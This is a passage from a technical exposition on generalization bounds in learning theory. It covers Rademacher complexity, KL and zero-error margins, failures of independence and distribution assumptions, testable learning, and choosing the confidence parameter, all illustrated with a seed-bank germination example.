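Symmetrization leads to such a measure. Swapping the i-th example of the real sample with the i-th of the imaginary one leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a coin flip can decide each swap. In the formulas, the flips become independent random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class on S is

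R_S = the average, over the random signs, of the largest value of (1/m) Σ σᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ) over h in H,

where ℓ(h, zᵢ) is the loss of h on the i-th example. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of such quantities. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R_S + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

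The proof first uses symmetrization to show that the largest gap is on average at most twice the average of R_S. It then applies McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of the sample that changes only slightly when one example changes. Replacing one example changes the largest gap and R_S by at most 1/m each, so both stay close to their averages. The deviation of the largest gap adds one square-root term to the bound, and the deviation of R_S adds two because R_S enters the bound with a factor of 2.

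For binary classifiers, computing R_S amounts to fitting random labels. The loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2 if we write the labels and predictions as +1 and −1, and substituting this into the definition gives

2R_S = 1 − 2 × (the average lowest error rate on coin-flip labels).

The learner replaces each example's real label with a coin flip, finds the hypothesis that best fits the random labels and records its error rate. It repeats this many times and averages the error rates. If the best hypothesis is still wrong half the time, the class can't fit noise and R_S is zero. If it fits every random labelling perfectly, as large neural networks can, then 2R_S = 1 and the bound is useless.

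For single intervals, 2R_S can be estimated without a computer. Suppose we sort the 10,000 seeds by moisture and flip a coin for each one. The best window is the stretch in which heads outnumber tails by the most, and this excess averages about √(πm/2), or 125, by random walk theory. Predicting heads inside the window and tails outside it therefore gets about 4,875 flips wrong, compared with 5,000 for guessing, so 2R_S is about 0.025.

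This figure is the same for any sample with distinct readings, and no higher if some readings repeat. The staff therefore know that the average of R_S is at most this figure, and they can skip the second use of McDiarmid's inequality. Their margin is 0.025 + √(ln 20/20,000), or about 0.037. It covers windows with any endpoints, not just those on a grid, and is about a quarter of the VC margin for the same class.

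When fitting random labels is too hard, the learner can bound R_S from the number of labellings. Sutherland combines that bound with Sauer's lemma and shows that the largest gap is on average at most √( (2d/m)(ln(m/d) + 1) ). For five windows and 10,000 seeds, this bound is 0.126, and adding the allowance for one-sided confidence gives a margin of 0.138. That is about half the VC margin, which also uses Sauer's lemma.

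A learner who stops searching early in the threshold test can still trust a pass, but stopping early on the random labels underestimates how well the class can fit them, so R_S comes out too small and the margin no longer guarantees anything. The learner therefore needs either the exact best fit to the random labels or a proven lower bound on its error. For classes such as halfspaces, this runs into the same NP-hardness as before.

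### Smaller margins at low error

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a hypothesis that errs half the time. On 10,000 examples, the training error of such a hypothesis has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if the true risk is 10% and 0.1 points if it is 1%. The margin should therefore be smaller when the training error is low.

The extreme case is M = 0. A hypothesis whose true risk exceeds ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). By the union bound, the chance that any such hypothesis in the class is perfect on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

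ε = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

This margin has no square root, so halving it takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many. For a million rules, 10,000 seeds and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0017. If the staff wanted to certify a 1% error rate and found a rule with no training errors, 1,682 seeds would be enough, whereas the ordinary margin requires 87,522. The proof only uses the fact that the rule made no mistakes on the sample, so it doesn't assume L* = 0.

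Symmetrization gives an analogous margin for infinite classes. If a hypothesis makes no mistakes on the real sample and at least εm/2 on the imaginary one, randomly swapping points between the two samples leaves all of those mistakes in the imaginary sample with probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The resulting margin is (2/m)(log₂ Π(2m) + log₂(2/δ)). For five windows and 10,000 seeds, it is 0.026, a tenth of the general VC margin.

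Most training errors are neither zero nor close to one half. Langford and McAllester work with a bound that covers the whole range, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero if q = p and grows as they move apart. A hypothesis with true risk p has a training error of q or lower, for q below p, with probability at most e^(−m·D(q‖p)). So with probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis in the class has a true risk p above its training error q unless

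D(q‖p) ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

The largest p that satisfies this is the upper bound on the true risk, and a computer finds it in a moment. At q = 0 it reproduces the zero-error margin. Because D(q‖p) is always at least 2(q − p)², it is never worse than the one-sided margin from Hoeffding's inequality. A looser version shows how the margin depends on the training error. With A = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, every h satisfies

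L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √(2A·L_S(h)) + 2A.

The middle term shrinks with the square root of the training error, and at very low error the last term takes over.

For the seed bank's million rules, the best window errs on 7% of the sample, and the KL bound limits its true risk to 8.6%. The margin is therefore 0.016, compared with 0.0296 under the union bound. With a 10% target, the class passes with up to 830 mistakes instead of 700, so the seed bank's result is no longer borderline. Even the five-window rules on the fixed grid pass with up to 687 mistakes.

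Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) obtained a similar gain for infinite classes in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. They compute Rademacher averages only over the functions with small empirical error, since the others cannot have the lowest training error.

### Using the training errors of the whole class

Langford and McAllester take the idea of competition further. Suppose one hypothesis in a finite class has a training error of 0, all the others have 1/2, and the uniform margin is 1/5. The usual conclusion is that the first hypothesis has a true risk below 1/5. But the margin also implies that the others have true risks of at least 3/10, and a hypothesis with that much risk is very unlikely to have zero training error on a large sample. The learner can therefore exclude them when counting hypotheses. The effective size of the class is then tiny, and the true risk of the first hypothesis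 is probably very near zero.

Their bound makes this precise with the histogram of training errors. For each candidate value p of the true risk, let N(p) be the number of hypotheses with training errors close to p. The bound on the true risk is the largest p for which

D(M‖p) ≤ ( ln(2N(p)) + ln(4m/δ) ) / m

If N(p) is zero, the first logarithm is zero too. The margin uses N(p) in place of the class size |H|, but its confidence term is larger. The learner can compute the whole margin because the histogram depends only on the sample.

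This bound would not help the seed bank. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, "close to p" means within about 3.5 percentage points, and the larger confidence term cancels the benefit unless N(p) is 12 or less, but thousands of windows differ from the best one by a few grid steps and have almost the same training error. The bound helps when ln|H| is a sizeable fraction of m. One example in the paper is the class of decision trees whose size is a tenth of the sample size, where nearly all trees err about half the time and only an exponentially small fraction do much better. The learner then needs a way to count the trees at each error level, which may be harder than finding the best tree.

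### Why the best learner does not give the best certificate

The margins so far all bound the largest gap between training error and true risk. Learning theorists also look for the algorithm whose output has the lowest guaranteed true risk, but the best results on that problem don't carry over to the threshold test.

When L* = 0, the ERM's error is at most of order (d/m)·ln(m/d), and for some classes and distributions a bad choice among the hypotheses with zero training error reaches that order. The best possible order is d/m, which an algorithm by Hanneke first reached in 2015. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) shows that a very simple method reaches it on average. The method splits the sample into three parts, runs ERM on each, and takes a majority vote of the three classifiers.

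The vote must be allowed to fall outside H, because no algorithm that always outputs a member of H can reach the optimal rate in general. Suppose the three ERMs predict germination for moisture from 5% to 8%, from 7% to 12% and from 11% to 14%. At least two of them agree on germination from 7% to 8% and from 11% to 12%, so the vote is two separate windows. If the vote predicts well, the staff have a useful rule, but they haven't shown that any single window meets the target.

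In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues settled the general case, in which L* can have any value. Their learner also leaves the class. It averages the predictions of rules trained on growing portions of the sample, then uses fresh examples to choose a cutoff that turns the average into a yes or no. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true risk is at most

L* + 2·10⁸ × ( √( L*(d + ln(48/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(48/δ)) / m ).

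No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor at any value of L*. The guarantee for ERM is worse by a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the part of the first term that depends on d, and by a factor of ln(m/d) in the corresponding part of the second. With L* = 0.07, d = 10 and m = 10,000, those factors are about 1.6 and 6.9. The optimal rate is therefore only modestly better than the ERM guarantee unless L* is close to zero.

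The new bound cannot serve as a certificate because, like any agnostic guarantee, it is stated in terms of L*, which the staff don't know. This is a more basic problem than its constant.

The constant would be a serious obstacle anyway. For 10,000 seeds and L* = 0.07, the bound on the error rate is about 2.5 million. Reducing the term added to L* to 0.03 would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ examples. The constant probably reflects the proof much more than the learner's real performance, but we can certify only what the proof guarantees.

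With a small constant, such a learner could in principle support a refutation. If its error on fresh examples were far above the target, the bound would imply that L* is also high. The refutation line τ + t already gives the staff an easier way to do this.

### Margins for the seed bank

The table uses δ = 0.05. The union bound and VC rows cover both directions of the gap, and the other rows cover only the direction needed for a pass. With a 10% target, any margin above 0.10 rules out a pass.

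| Class | Method | Margin at m = 10,000 | Margin at m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rule fixed in advance | Hoeffding | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| one window, a million rules | union bound | 0.0296 | 0.0030 |
| one window, a million rules | KL bound, training error 7% | 0.016 | 0.0015 |
| one window, a million rules | zero training error | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| one window, any ends | fit to random labels | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
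| one window, any ends | VC bound | 0.137 | 0.016 |
| five windows, ends on the grid | union bound | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| five windows, 32-bit ends | union bound | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| five windows, any ends | Rademacher bound with Sauer's lemma | 0.138 | 0.017 |
| five windows, any ends | VC bound | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| five windows, any ends | chaining with constant 60 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| five windows, any ends | zero training error | 0.026 | 0.0004 |

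## Conditions on the data, the loss and the class

Every margin in the table also depends on conditions unrelated to the size of the class. The examples must be independent and come from the distribution on which the staff will use the rule. The loss must have a known range, and the staff must fix the class before they look at the data. If any of these conditions fails, the formulas still give a number, but the margin is no longer guaranteed.

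### Independent draws

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected value of an exponential of the summed losses. Because the examples are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor per example, which gives the m in e^(−2mε²).

Suppose a hospital fits a rule to 10,000 records, ten nearly identical ones from each of 1,000 patients. A rule that is wrong on one of a patient's records is usually wrong on all ten, so the training error is in effect an average over 1,000 patients. For a class of a million rules and δ = 0.05, the margin is then √(17.504/2,000), or 0.094, instead of the 0.03 that 10,000 independent records would give. With a training error of 7%, the hospital would think the class had met a 10% target, but it could only show that the best rule in the class errs on at most about 16% of new records.

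*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys bounds that require knowing which examples depend on each other but not how strongly. One of them, Janson's inequality, replaces m in Hoeffding's exponent with m/χ, where χ is roughly the number of groups needed to sort the examples so that no group contains two dependent ones. The hospital needs ten groups, each with one record per patient, so m/χ = 1,000. If a patient's records were only loosely related, the training error would be more accurate than this bound suggests, but to claim that extra accuracy the hospital would have to prove it for every rule in the class. Zhang and Amini note that it is usually much easier to tell whether two examples are dependent than to measure how strongly.

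Measurements taken in sequence rarely fall into such clean groups, because each one depends a little on all the earlier ones. The standard method, which *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces to Yu (1994), divides the sequence into nearly independent blocks and counts blocks instead of examples. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) works out how keeping one example per block affects the guarantee. Let β(g) measure the dependence between examples g steps apart. Then B kept examples behave exactly like an independent sample, except with probability at most (B − 1)β(g), which the learner adds to δ.

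For example, suppose β starts at 1 and halves with every step. If the learner keeps every tenth of 10,000 measurements, the added failure probability is 999/1,024, which makes the guarantee worthless. Keeping every twentieth leaves only 500 examples but adds less than 0.0005 to the failure probability, and the margin for a million rules is 0.13.

This argument covers the whole sample at once, so it also works for a whole class. An effective sample size calculated for one fixed rule does not extend to a class as easily. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) notes that putting such a number into a Rademacher bound is not enough, and that the complexity has to be computed over blocks.

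The easiest way to notice dependence is to check whether several records come from the same patient, plant or machine. Duplicates can also have different file names, so *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* compares fingerprints of the decoded recordings. Without this step, several of its networks reached an implausible 100% accuracy.

A second sample does not help if its records come from the same patients as the first. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested this on brain recordings from people with and without major depression, cut into short segments. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. A simple model scored 0.9996 when the researchers split the segments at random into training and test sets, and 0.939 when they kept each person's segments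 together. They also trained a model only to recognize individuals, and looking up the diagnosis of whoever it recognized separated the two groups perfectly. A large difference between a random split and a split by person is therefore a good warning sign that a model is recognizing people.

The number of independent units can be much smaller than the number of examples. *MalariaNet* describes a widely used set of 27,558 cell images that come from about 200 patient slides. For a million rules, the margin would be 0.018 if every image counted as an independent example, but it is about 0.21 if each slide counts as one example.

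### The same distribution

Hoeffding's inequality does not require the examples to be identically distributed. The proof uses that condition only to equate the average of L_S(h) with L_D(h). If half of the seeds come from a dry store and half from a damp one, the training error accurately estimates the error on an equal mixture of the two. If the best window errs on 2% of the dry store's seeds and 12% of the damp store's, its training error will be near 7%. The class may then correctly pass a 10% target for the mixture, even though the window misses that target in the damp store.

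A pass gives no information about seeds from a source that the sample does not represent. For example, another species might germinate only outside the chosen window, and the certified rule would then be wrong almost every time. Sterkenburg adds that a shift in the data puts the definition of true risk in doubt, because L_D refers to one fixed distribution.

To apply the certificate to the new source, the staff need to know how it is related to the old one. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than v, the error rate rises by at most v. If the sources differ only in how common each moisture reading is, and no reading is more than B times as common in the new source, the error rate is at most B times as high. With B = 2, a certified error rate of at most 10% becomes at most 20%. If the new source produces readings that never occur in the old one, no finite B exists. *Reliable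 Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* gives more refined bounds that also include the factor B.

The staff can look for a shift by comparing moisture readings from the two sources, but this cannot reveal a change in how moisture affects germination. To detect that, they have to plant some of the new seeds. Planting also solves the problem, because a fresh sample of a thousand seeds gives the window's error rate in the new source with a margin of 0.039.

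### Bounded loss

Hoeffding's inequality also depends on the range of the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and c instead of 0 and 1, every margin based on the inequality is c times as large. The 0–1 loss is bounded by 1, but squared error and many losses measured in money have no upper limit.

Suppose one seed in 10,000 carries a fungus, and admitting an infected seed to the store costs the seed bank 1,000,000. All other mistakes cost nothing. A rule that admits every infected seed has a true risk of 100 per seed. A sample of 1,000 seeds contains no infected seed with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90, and the training error is then zero. In the remaining 10% of samples it is at least 1,000, ten times the true risk. With c = 1,000,000, the formula still gives a valid margin for a single rule, but that margin is 38,700. The staff would need about 30,000 seeds to have a 95% chance of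 seeing at least one infected seed.

The usual remedies are to clip the loss or make assumptions about its moments. Clipping replaces every loss above some limit B with B, so the margin is B times the margin for the 0–1 loss. Because clipping can only lower a loss, the true risk is at least as large as the clipped risk. A refutation based on clipped losses therefore also holds for the original loss, but a hypothesis that passes with clipped losses may still fail with the original loss. With B = 1,000, the rule that admits the fungus has a clipped risk of 0.1.

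For a pass, the staff must also bound the loss that clipping removes, which they can do by assuming that every rule in the class has an average squared loss of at most v. Since ℓ − B is never more than ℓ²/(4B), clipping at B lowers a rule's average loss by at most v/(4B). For a million rules and 10,000 seeds, the one-sided margin is 0.029B. If v = 4, clipping at B = 6 makes the margin and the clipping bound about equal, and together they add 0.34 to the clipped training error.

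The sample cannot confirm the assumption about v, since the fungus does not appear in 90% of samples of 1,000. If a handful of examples account for most of the training error, there is reason to doubt the assumption, but the absence of such examples proves little. It's safer to work out the worst possible loss from the consequences of a mistake.

### A class fixed before the data

The union bound adds failure probabilities over a list of hypotheses, and the list must not depend on the sample. If the staff choose the class after looking at the data, they have to count every hypothesis they could have ended up with.

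Suppose the seed bank measures 10,000 genetic markers per seed. The staff keep the 20 markers that best match germination in the sample, then fit a class of a million rules to those 20. Counting only the million rules gives a margin of 0.03. But there are about 10^61.6 ways to choose 20 markers from 10,000, and the staff could have chosen any of them, depending on the data. The class must therefore include the rules for every possible choice, which gives it about 10^67.6 members and a margin of 0.089.

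The smaller margin can fail. Suppose the markers and the outcomes are coin flips, so every rule has a true risk of 50%. With 10,000 seeds, the 20 best markers each agree with the outcome on about 51.6% of the sample. A majority vote of the 20, with a coin flip for ties, is wrong on only about 44.4% of the sample. The gap of 0.056 is almost twice the supposed margin of 0.03, even though the vote involves no further fitting once the staff have picked the markers. The correct margin of 0.089 covers the gap.

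Sterkenburg discusses an extreme version of this mistake, in which someone sees the data, picks a rule that fits them perfectly, and declares a class that contains only that rule. A class with one rule has a margin of 0.012, so it would pass almost any target. The guarantee does not apply, because it describes what will probably happen with a class chosen before sampling, and here a different sample would have led to a different class.

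If the staff settled on moisture windows only after plotting these 10,000 seeds, the class should also include the other kinds of rule they would have tried if the plot had looked different. Usually nobody can list these, so it's easier to split the sample. The staff can choose the markers using 5,000 seeds and fit the million rules to the other 5,000, which gives a margin of 0.042. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends the same separation for test data, with feature selection, normalization and the filling-in of missing values fitted on the training data alone.

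To check for this problem, the staff can replace the outcomes with coin flips and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of markers. If accuracy on the sample is clearly above 50%, the procedure is more flexible than its final step suggests.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Unlike the class, the staff can choose the threshold τ after seeing the data. Every verdict follows from the inequalities M − ε ≤ L* ≤ M + ε, which hold on any good sample and do not involve τ. The staff can therefore find M first and then report the lowest target that the class passes, which is M + ε, or 0.10 when M = 0.07 and ε = 0.03.

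The sharper refutation line τ + t uses the full δ = 0.05 on each side, which is safe only if τ is fixed in advance. If the staff choose τ after seeing the sample, they could cause a false pass on some samples and a false refutation on others, with a total probability of up to 0.10. To keep the total within 0.05, they need to use either 0.025 on each side or the two-sided margin ε for both verdicts.

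### Conditions that the learner can test

So far the staff have had to know or hope that the conditions hold. They can test some conditions on the sample, and a research area called testable learning studies how. It began with the computational problem of finding the best halfspace, which is NP-hard in general but has much faster algorithms if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Those algorithms have no guarantees if the inputs are not Gaussian.

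No finite sample can show that a distribution is close to Gaussian in the sense that all events have nearly the same probability under both. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) explain why in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*. A distribution that is uniform over far more than m² points drawn from a Gaussian differs from the Gaussian as much as possible, since it puts all its probability on a finite set. But a sample of m points from this distribution will probably contain no repeats, and without repeats it looks exactly like a sample from the Gaussian.

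Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, avoided this obstacle by asking for less. Their tester only has to check that the learner will work. They pair it with a learner and require two things:

- Soundness (they call it composability): for any distribution, if the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner outputs a hypothesis with true risk at most L* + α.
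- Completeness: if the inputs really do follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

Here α is the allowed excess error. Repeating the test can bring the 1/4 and 3/4 as close to 0 and 1 as desired. Without completeness, a tester that always rejects would satisfy the definition.

The learner's error on fresh data does not alone show whether its hypothesis is near-optimal. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan consider a learner with α = 0.01 whose hypothesis errs on 25% of fresh examples. Every hypothesis in the class could err on at least 24%, or the class could contain an almost perfect hypothesis that the learner missed because the inputs were not Gaussian.

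A learner faces the same difficulty when trying to refute a class without knowing M, and a sound tester helps. Suppose the tester accepts and the hypothesis errs on 25% of 10,000 fresh examples. Unless one of the two guarantees has failed, the hypothesis's true risk is at least 23.8% and L* is at least 22.8%, so the class misses a 10% target. If the tester rejects, the result doesn't settle whether the class can meet the target.

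For halfspaces, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester compares the data's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few features, with those of a Gaussian. They prove that if these moments match closely enough, every halfspace is well approximated by a low-degree polynomial under the true distribution, which is the only condition their learner needs. For a fixed α, the running time is polynomial in the number of features. Gollakota and colleagues reduced it to match that of the best known algorithms that assume a Gaussian without testing for it.

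#### How many examples testing takes

Gollakota and colleagues also found that Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class can fit random labels, governs the number of examples that testable learning needs. Let ρ be the complexity of the class's predictions, written as +1 and −1, which is essentially the quantity 2R_S from before. Their tester works as follows:

1. Draw a sample and set the labels aside.
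2. Compute ρ on the inputs.
3. If ρ is above α/4, reject.
4. Otherwise, accept and output the ERM for the original labels.

Completeness holds if the sample is large enough for the average of ρ under the assumed distribution to be at most α/5, with about 1/α² further examples to keep the measured ρ close to that average. Soundness follows from the 2ε guarantee, because ε can be ρ plus a small sampling term. In the resulting bound, 2ρ is at most α/2, and a large enough sample keeps the rest below α/2.

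The lower bound also uses a finite set of points. Suppose the average of ρ is still at least 5α at some large sample size M₀. Draw M₀ points from the assumed distribution, label them by coin flips, and let D be uniform over these labelled points. A tester that gets at most √M₀/100 examples will almost never get the same point twice, so it has to accept. Because the class can fit random labels fairly well, some hypothesis errs on at most 1/2 − 2α of the points. But the learner gets only a tiny fraction of the labels, and the others are independent of these, so its error will be above 1/2 − α. Testable learning therefore needs at least on the order of √M₀ examples.

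The two bounds agree up to a square, and together they show that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for testable learning. It is not necessary if the learner simply trusts the assumption, and learning can then take much less time. For example, a known algorithm learns convex sets in n dimensions in time roughly n^√n for Gaussian inputs and a fixed α, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n.

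#### Testing assumptions about noise

Many fast algorithms also assume a condition on the labels, such as Massart noise. Under this condition, some halfspace gives the correct labels, and each label is flipped with a probability that depends on the input but never exceeds a fixed bound below one half. A learner cannot check this directly, because estimating the flip probability at an input would require seeing that input many times.

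Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, found an indirect test for halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian inputs. In the simpler case, where every label has the same flip probability, the learner first runs an algorithm designed for this noise and obtains a halfspace h. Any better halfspace h′ must disagree with h on a fraction θ/π of the inputs, where θ is the angle between the two halfspaces.

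The tester checks that this holds approximately on the sample for every h′, both among all the points and among those that h misclassifies. It can't try every h′, so it cuts the space into thin slabs parallel to the boundary of h and compares low-degree moments in each slab with the Gaussian values.

Suppose h errs on at most a fraction 1/2 − c of the sample, and the tester has confirmed the disagreement rates up to a factor of 1 ± c and an additive error α. Switching from h to h′ corrects the mistakes of h in the region where they disagree and adds a mistake at every other point there. The net reduction in error is therefore twice the share of points that h gets wrong in that region, minus the share of all points that lie in it. This is at most

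((1 − 2c)(1 + c) − (1 − c)) · θ/π + 2α = −2c² · θ/π + 2α,

which is never more than 2α. So no halfspace does noticeably better than h on this sample. Massart noise requires a more elaborate test, because the flipped labels can cluster in particular places, but the running time stays polynomial for any fixed limit below one half.

If the full test accepts, the training error of h is within α of M, even if the examples are not independent. Acceptance therefore gives the learner the proven lower bound on M that a refutation requires, without an exhaustive search. The learner needs independent examples to turn this bound into a statement about L*.

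The method breaks down as the flip probability approaches one half. At exactly one half the labels are random, so every halfspace errs half the time and ordinary learning is trivial. But Goel and colleagues show that testable learning takes more than polynomial time in this case, under standard hardness assumptions. The tester would have to accept random labels and certify that no halfspace does better than guessing, but no efficient algorithm is likely to distinguish random labels from labels that some halfspace predicts slightly better than chance.

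Similar tests exist for a change of distribution. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the distribution on which it will be used, and must either label the new data accurately or report that the distribution has shifted. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) proposes the same requirement for algorithms in general. An algorithm must either give a correct answer or refuse, and it must never refuse when the assumptions hold.

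## The confidence parameter and repeated tests

A sample can meet every condition and still be unrepresentative, in which case the test may give the wrong verdict. The confidence parameter δ limits how often that happens. This parameter is easy to overinterpret, and a learner who runs the test many times has to divide δ among the runs.

### Before and after the sample

Suppose the seed bank could repeat its whole experiment many times, each time with 10,000 new seeds from the same source. With δ = 0.05, the uniform bound would fail in at most 5% of the experiments. The staff have only one sample. The bound either holds on it or does not, and they cannot check which without the true risks. L* is also a fixed number, so a pass does not mean that there is a 95% chance that some interval meets the target. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares such bounds with confidence intervals, where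 the probability also refers to the random draw of the data.

Before sampling, the staff know that training error will probably be close to true error. Sterkenburg warns against concluding from this that, once they have seen a low training error, the true error is probably low. The second "probably" would have to express a degree of belief about this particular class, which the theorem does not provide. A further step of reasoning is needed, and Sterkenburg names two such steps after the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman.

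The Fisherian step says that either the training error is close to the true error or something exceptional has happened. If it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional event, the staff can conclude that the errors are close. The rarer the event, the more convincing this conclusion is, and an event with probability 1 in 20 is not very rare.

The Neymanian step justifies a policy of always acting on the test's result, for instance by throwing out a class with a high training error and starting again with another. Staff who follow this policy will be wrong only a small fraction of the time in the long run. That is a good reason to adopt the test, but it doesn't determine how much to trust today's pass. Testing the chosen interval on fresh seeds gives a smaller margin, but the problem remains because the guarantee for those seeds is also made before sampling.

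### When most classes are bad

How far the staff can trust a pass depends on how common good classes are among those they test. Suppose a seed bank measures 1,000 traits and, for each trait, tests a class of a million rules on a separate sample of 10,000 seeds. Ten of the classes meet the 10% target, and all ten pass. Each of the other 990 can pass falsely with probability up to 0.05, which allows an average of 49.5 false passes. In that worst case, about 83% of the expected 59.5 passes would be false, even though the test is wrong on fewer than 5% of the classes.

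The real rate of false passes is usually far lower. The margin of 0.03 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for rules that err half the time. A rule that errs on 10% of new seeds makes 1,000 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so its count would have to be ten standard deviations below average for it to pass. By the KL bound, the probability of that is at most about 10⁻²⁴. Even if all million rules had a true risk of exactly 10%, the class would pass falsely with probability at most 10⁻¹⁸.

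The KL margin removes most of this slack by letting the class pass with up to 830 mistakes. A rule with a true risk of 10% makes 830 mistakes or fewer in about 3 of every billion samples, so a million such rules give a false pass with probability at most about 0.3%. The true probability is lower, because many of the windows are nearly the same.

For infinite classes the slack can be very large. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, trained linear classifiers on simulated samples of 200 points. On the easiest problem the average true risk was about 0.0003, while the upper limit from the uniform VC bound averaged 0.907. On a harder problem the two figures were 0.14 and 0.999. A bound this loose will almost never produce a false pass, but it certified no classifier as better than chance at that sample size.

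All this assumes the conditions on the data and the class hold. If they don't, the probability of a false pass can be far higher than δ.

### The price of more confidence

The staff can choose a smaller δ instead of relying on slack. The finite-class margin depends on δ only through the logarithm of |H|/δ, so dividing δ by ten increases the margin exactly as much as multiplying the number of rules by ten. The table applies this to the 1,000 traits, again assuming that all ten good classes pass.

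| δ | Margin for a million rules, m = 10,000 | False passes among 990 bad classes, at most, on average | Share of passes that are false, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.01% |

Lowering the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million widens the margin by less than a percentage point. To keep the margin at 0.03, the staff would need 15,736 seeds instead of 9,725. Because either change is small, I see little reason to stay at 0.05 when a false pass would have serious consequences.

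Anyone running the test has to choose δ before looking at the data. Suppose the best window makes 650 mistakes. A pass needs only one direction of the bound, and the smallest δ at which this class passes is 10⁶·e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.035²), or about 0.00002. Announcing the pass with that δ would be invalid, because its value depends on the number of mistakes observed.

Suppose the staff must pay a fine of 1/δ for every false pass they announce at level δ. If they fix the level in advance, the average fine is at most δ × 1/δ = 1. The average can exceed 1 if they always announce the smallest of 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 at which the class passes. For a bad class that passes with probability exactly δ at each level, it is 0.045 × 20 + 0.0045 × 200 + 0.0005 × 2,000 = 2.8, and each further level, a tenth of the one before, adds 0.9.

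*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) defines a test as valid for levels chosen afterwards if the ratio of the error to the announced level averages at most 1, however the data determine the level. If p is the smallest δ at which the class passes, announcing the level 2√p satisfies this, because 1/(2√p) averages exactly 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. For the window with 650 mistakes, 2√p is about 0.01, which is 400 times p. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) develops confidence intervals of the same kind, for which the requirement reduces to the ordinary one when the level is fixed in advance.

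### Boosting a weak guarantee

Under uniform convergence, the ERM's guarantee depends only logarithmically on 1/δ. Other learners may have a guarantee only on average, like the majority vote of three ERMs, or only with probability one half. If a learner's average excess error is a, Markov's inequality bounds the excess by a/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a = 0.001, this bound is a tolerable 0.02 at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 0.001 it is 1, which is vacuous.

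*Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) replaces the factor 1/δ with a logarithm, using a method it credits to Schapire (1990). The learner splits the data into several parts, trains a candidate on each part except the last, and keeps the one with the lowest error on the last part.

Suppose each run finds a hypothesis with true risk at most α with probability one half. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) uses k = log₂(2/δ) runs, rounded up, so that all of them fail with probability at most δ/2. The other δ/2 is the allowed failure probability for the validation, which has to be accurate for only k candidates. By the 2ε argument, the candidate with the lowest validation error has a true risk of at most α plus twice the validation margin. For δ = 0.000001, 21 runs are enough, and 100,000 validation examples bring the validation margin below 0.01.

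*Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) notes that under the 0–1 loss, validation can boost confidence starting from any constant failure probability below 1, so the initial guarantee can hold with probability well below one half. The paper's own method, which handles more general learning goals, needs an initial failure probability below 1/3.

Weak starting points require more runs, as *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates. If a perfect hypothesis exists, Markov's inequality guarantees that each run succeeds with probability at least 3/4, and three runs are enough for δ = 0.05. If the benchmark risk is a and the goal is to be within ε of it, the average risk of a run is close to a whether the run is good or bad, so the inequality may guarantee success with probability only about 3ε/8. For ε = 0.1 and the same δ, the formula gives 99 runs.

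### Testing while the data arrive

The seeds may germinate over several months, and the staff may want to test after every thousand. If they use δ = 0.05 at each look, the guarantee covers each look separately, and after 20 looks the union bound no longer excludes a false verdict. With 20 independent samples, the chance of at least one false verdict could be as high as 64%. Looks at one growing sample overlap, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows. If a class has a single rule whose true risk exactly equals the target τ, then by the law of the iterated logarithm its training error will eventually exceed any refutation line of the form τ + c/√m. A tester who keeps looking is therefore certain to refute it falsely, though this may take an enormous number of seeds.

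The remedy is to give look k its own share δ_k and make the shares add up to at most δ, however many looks there are. A convenient choice is

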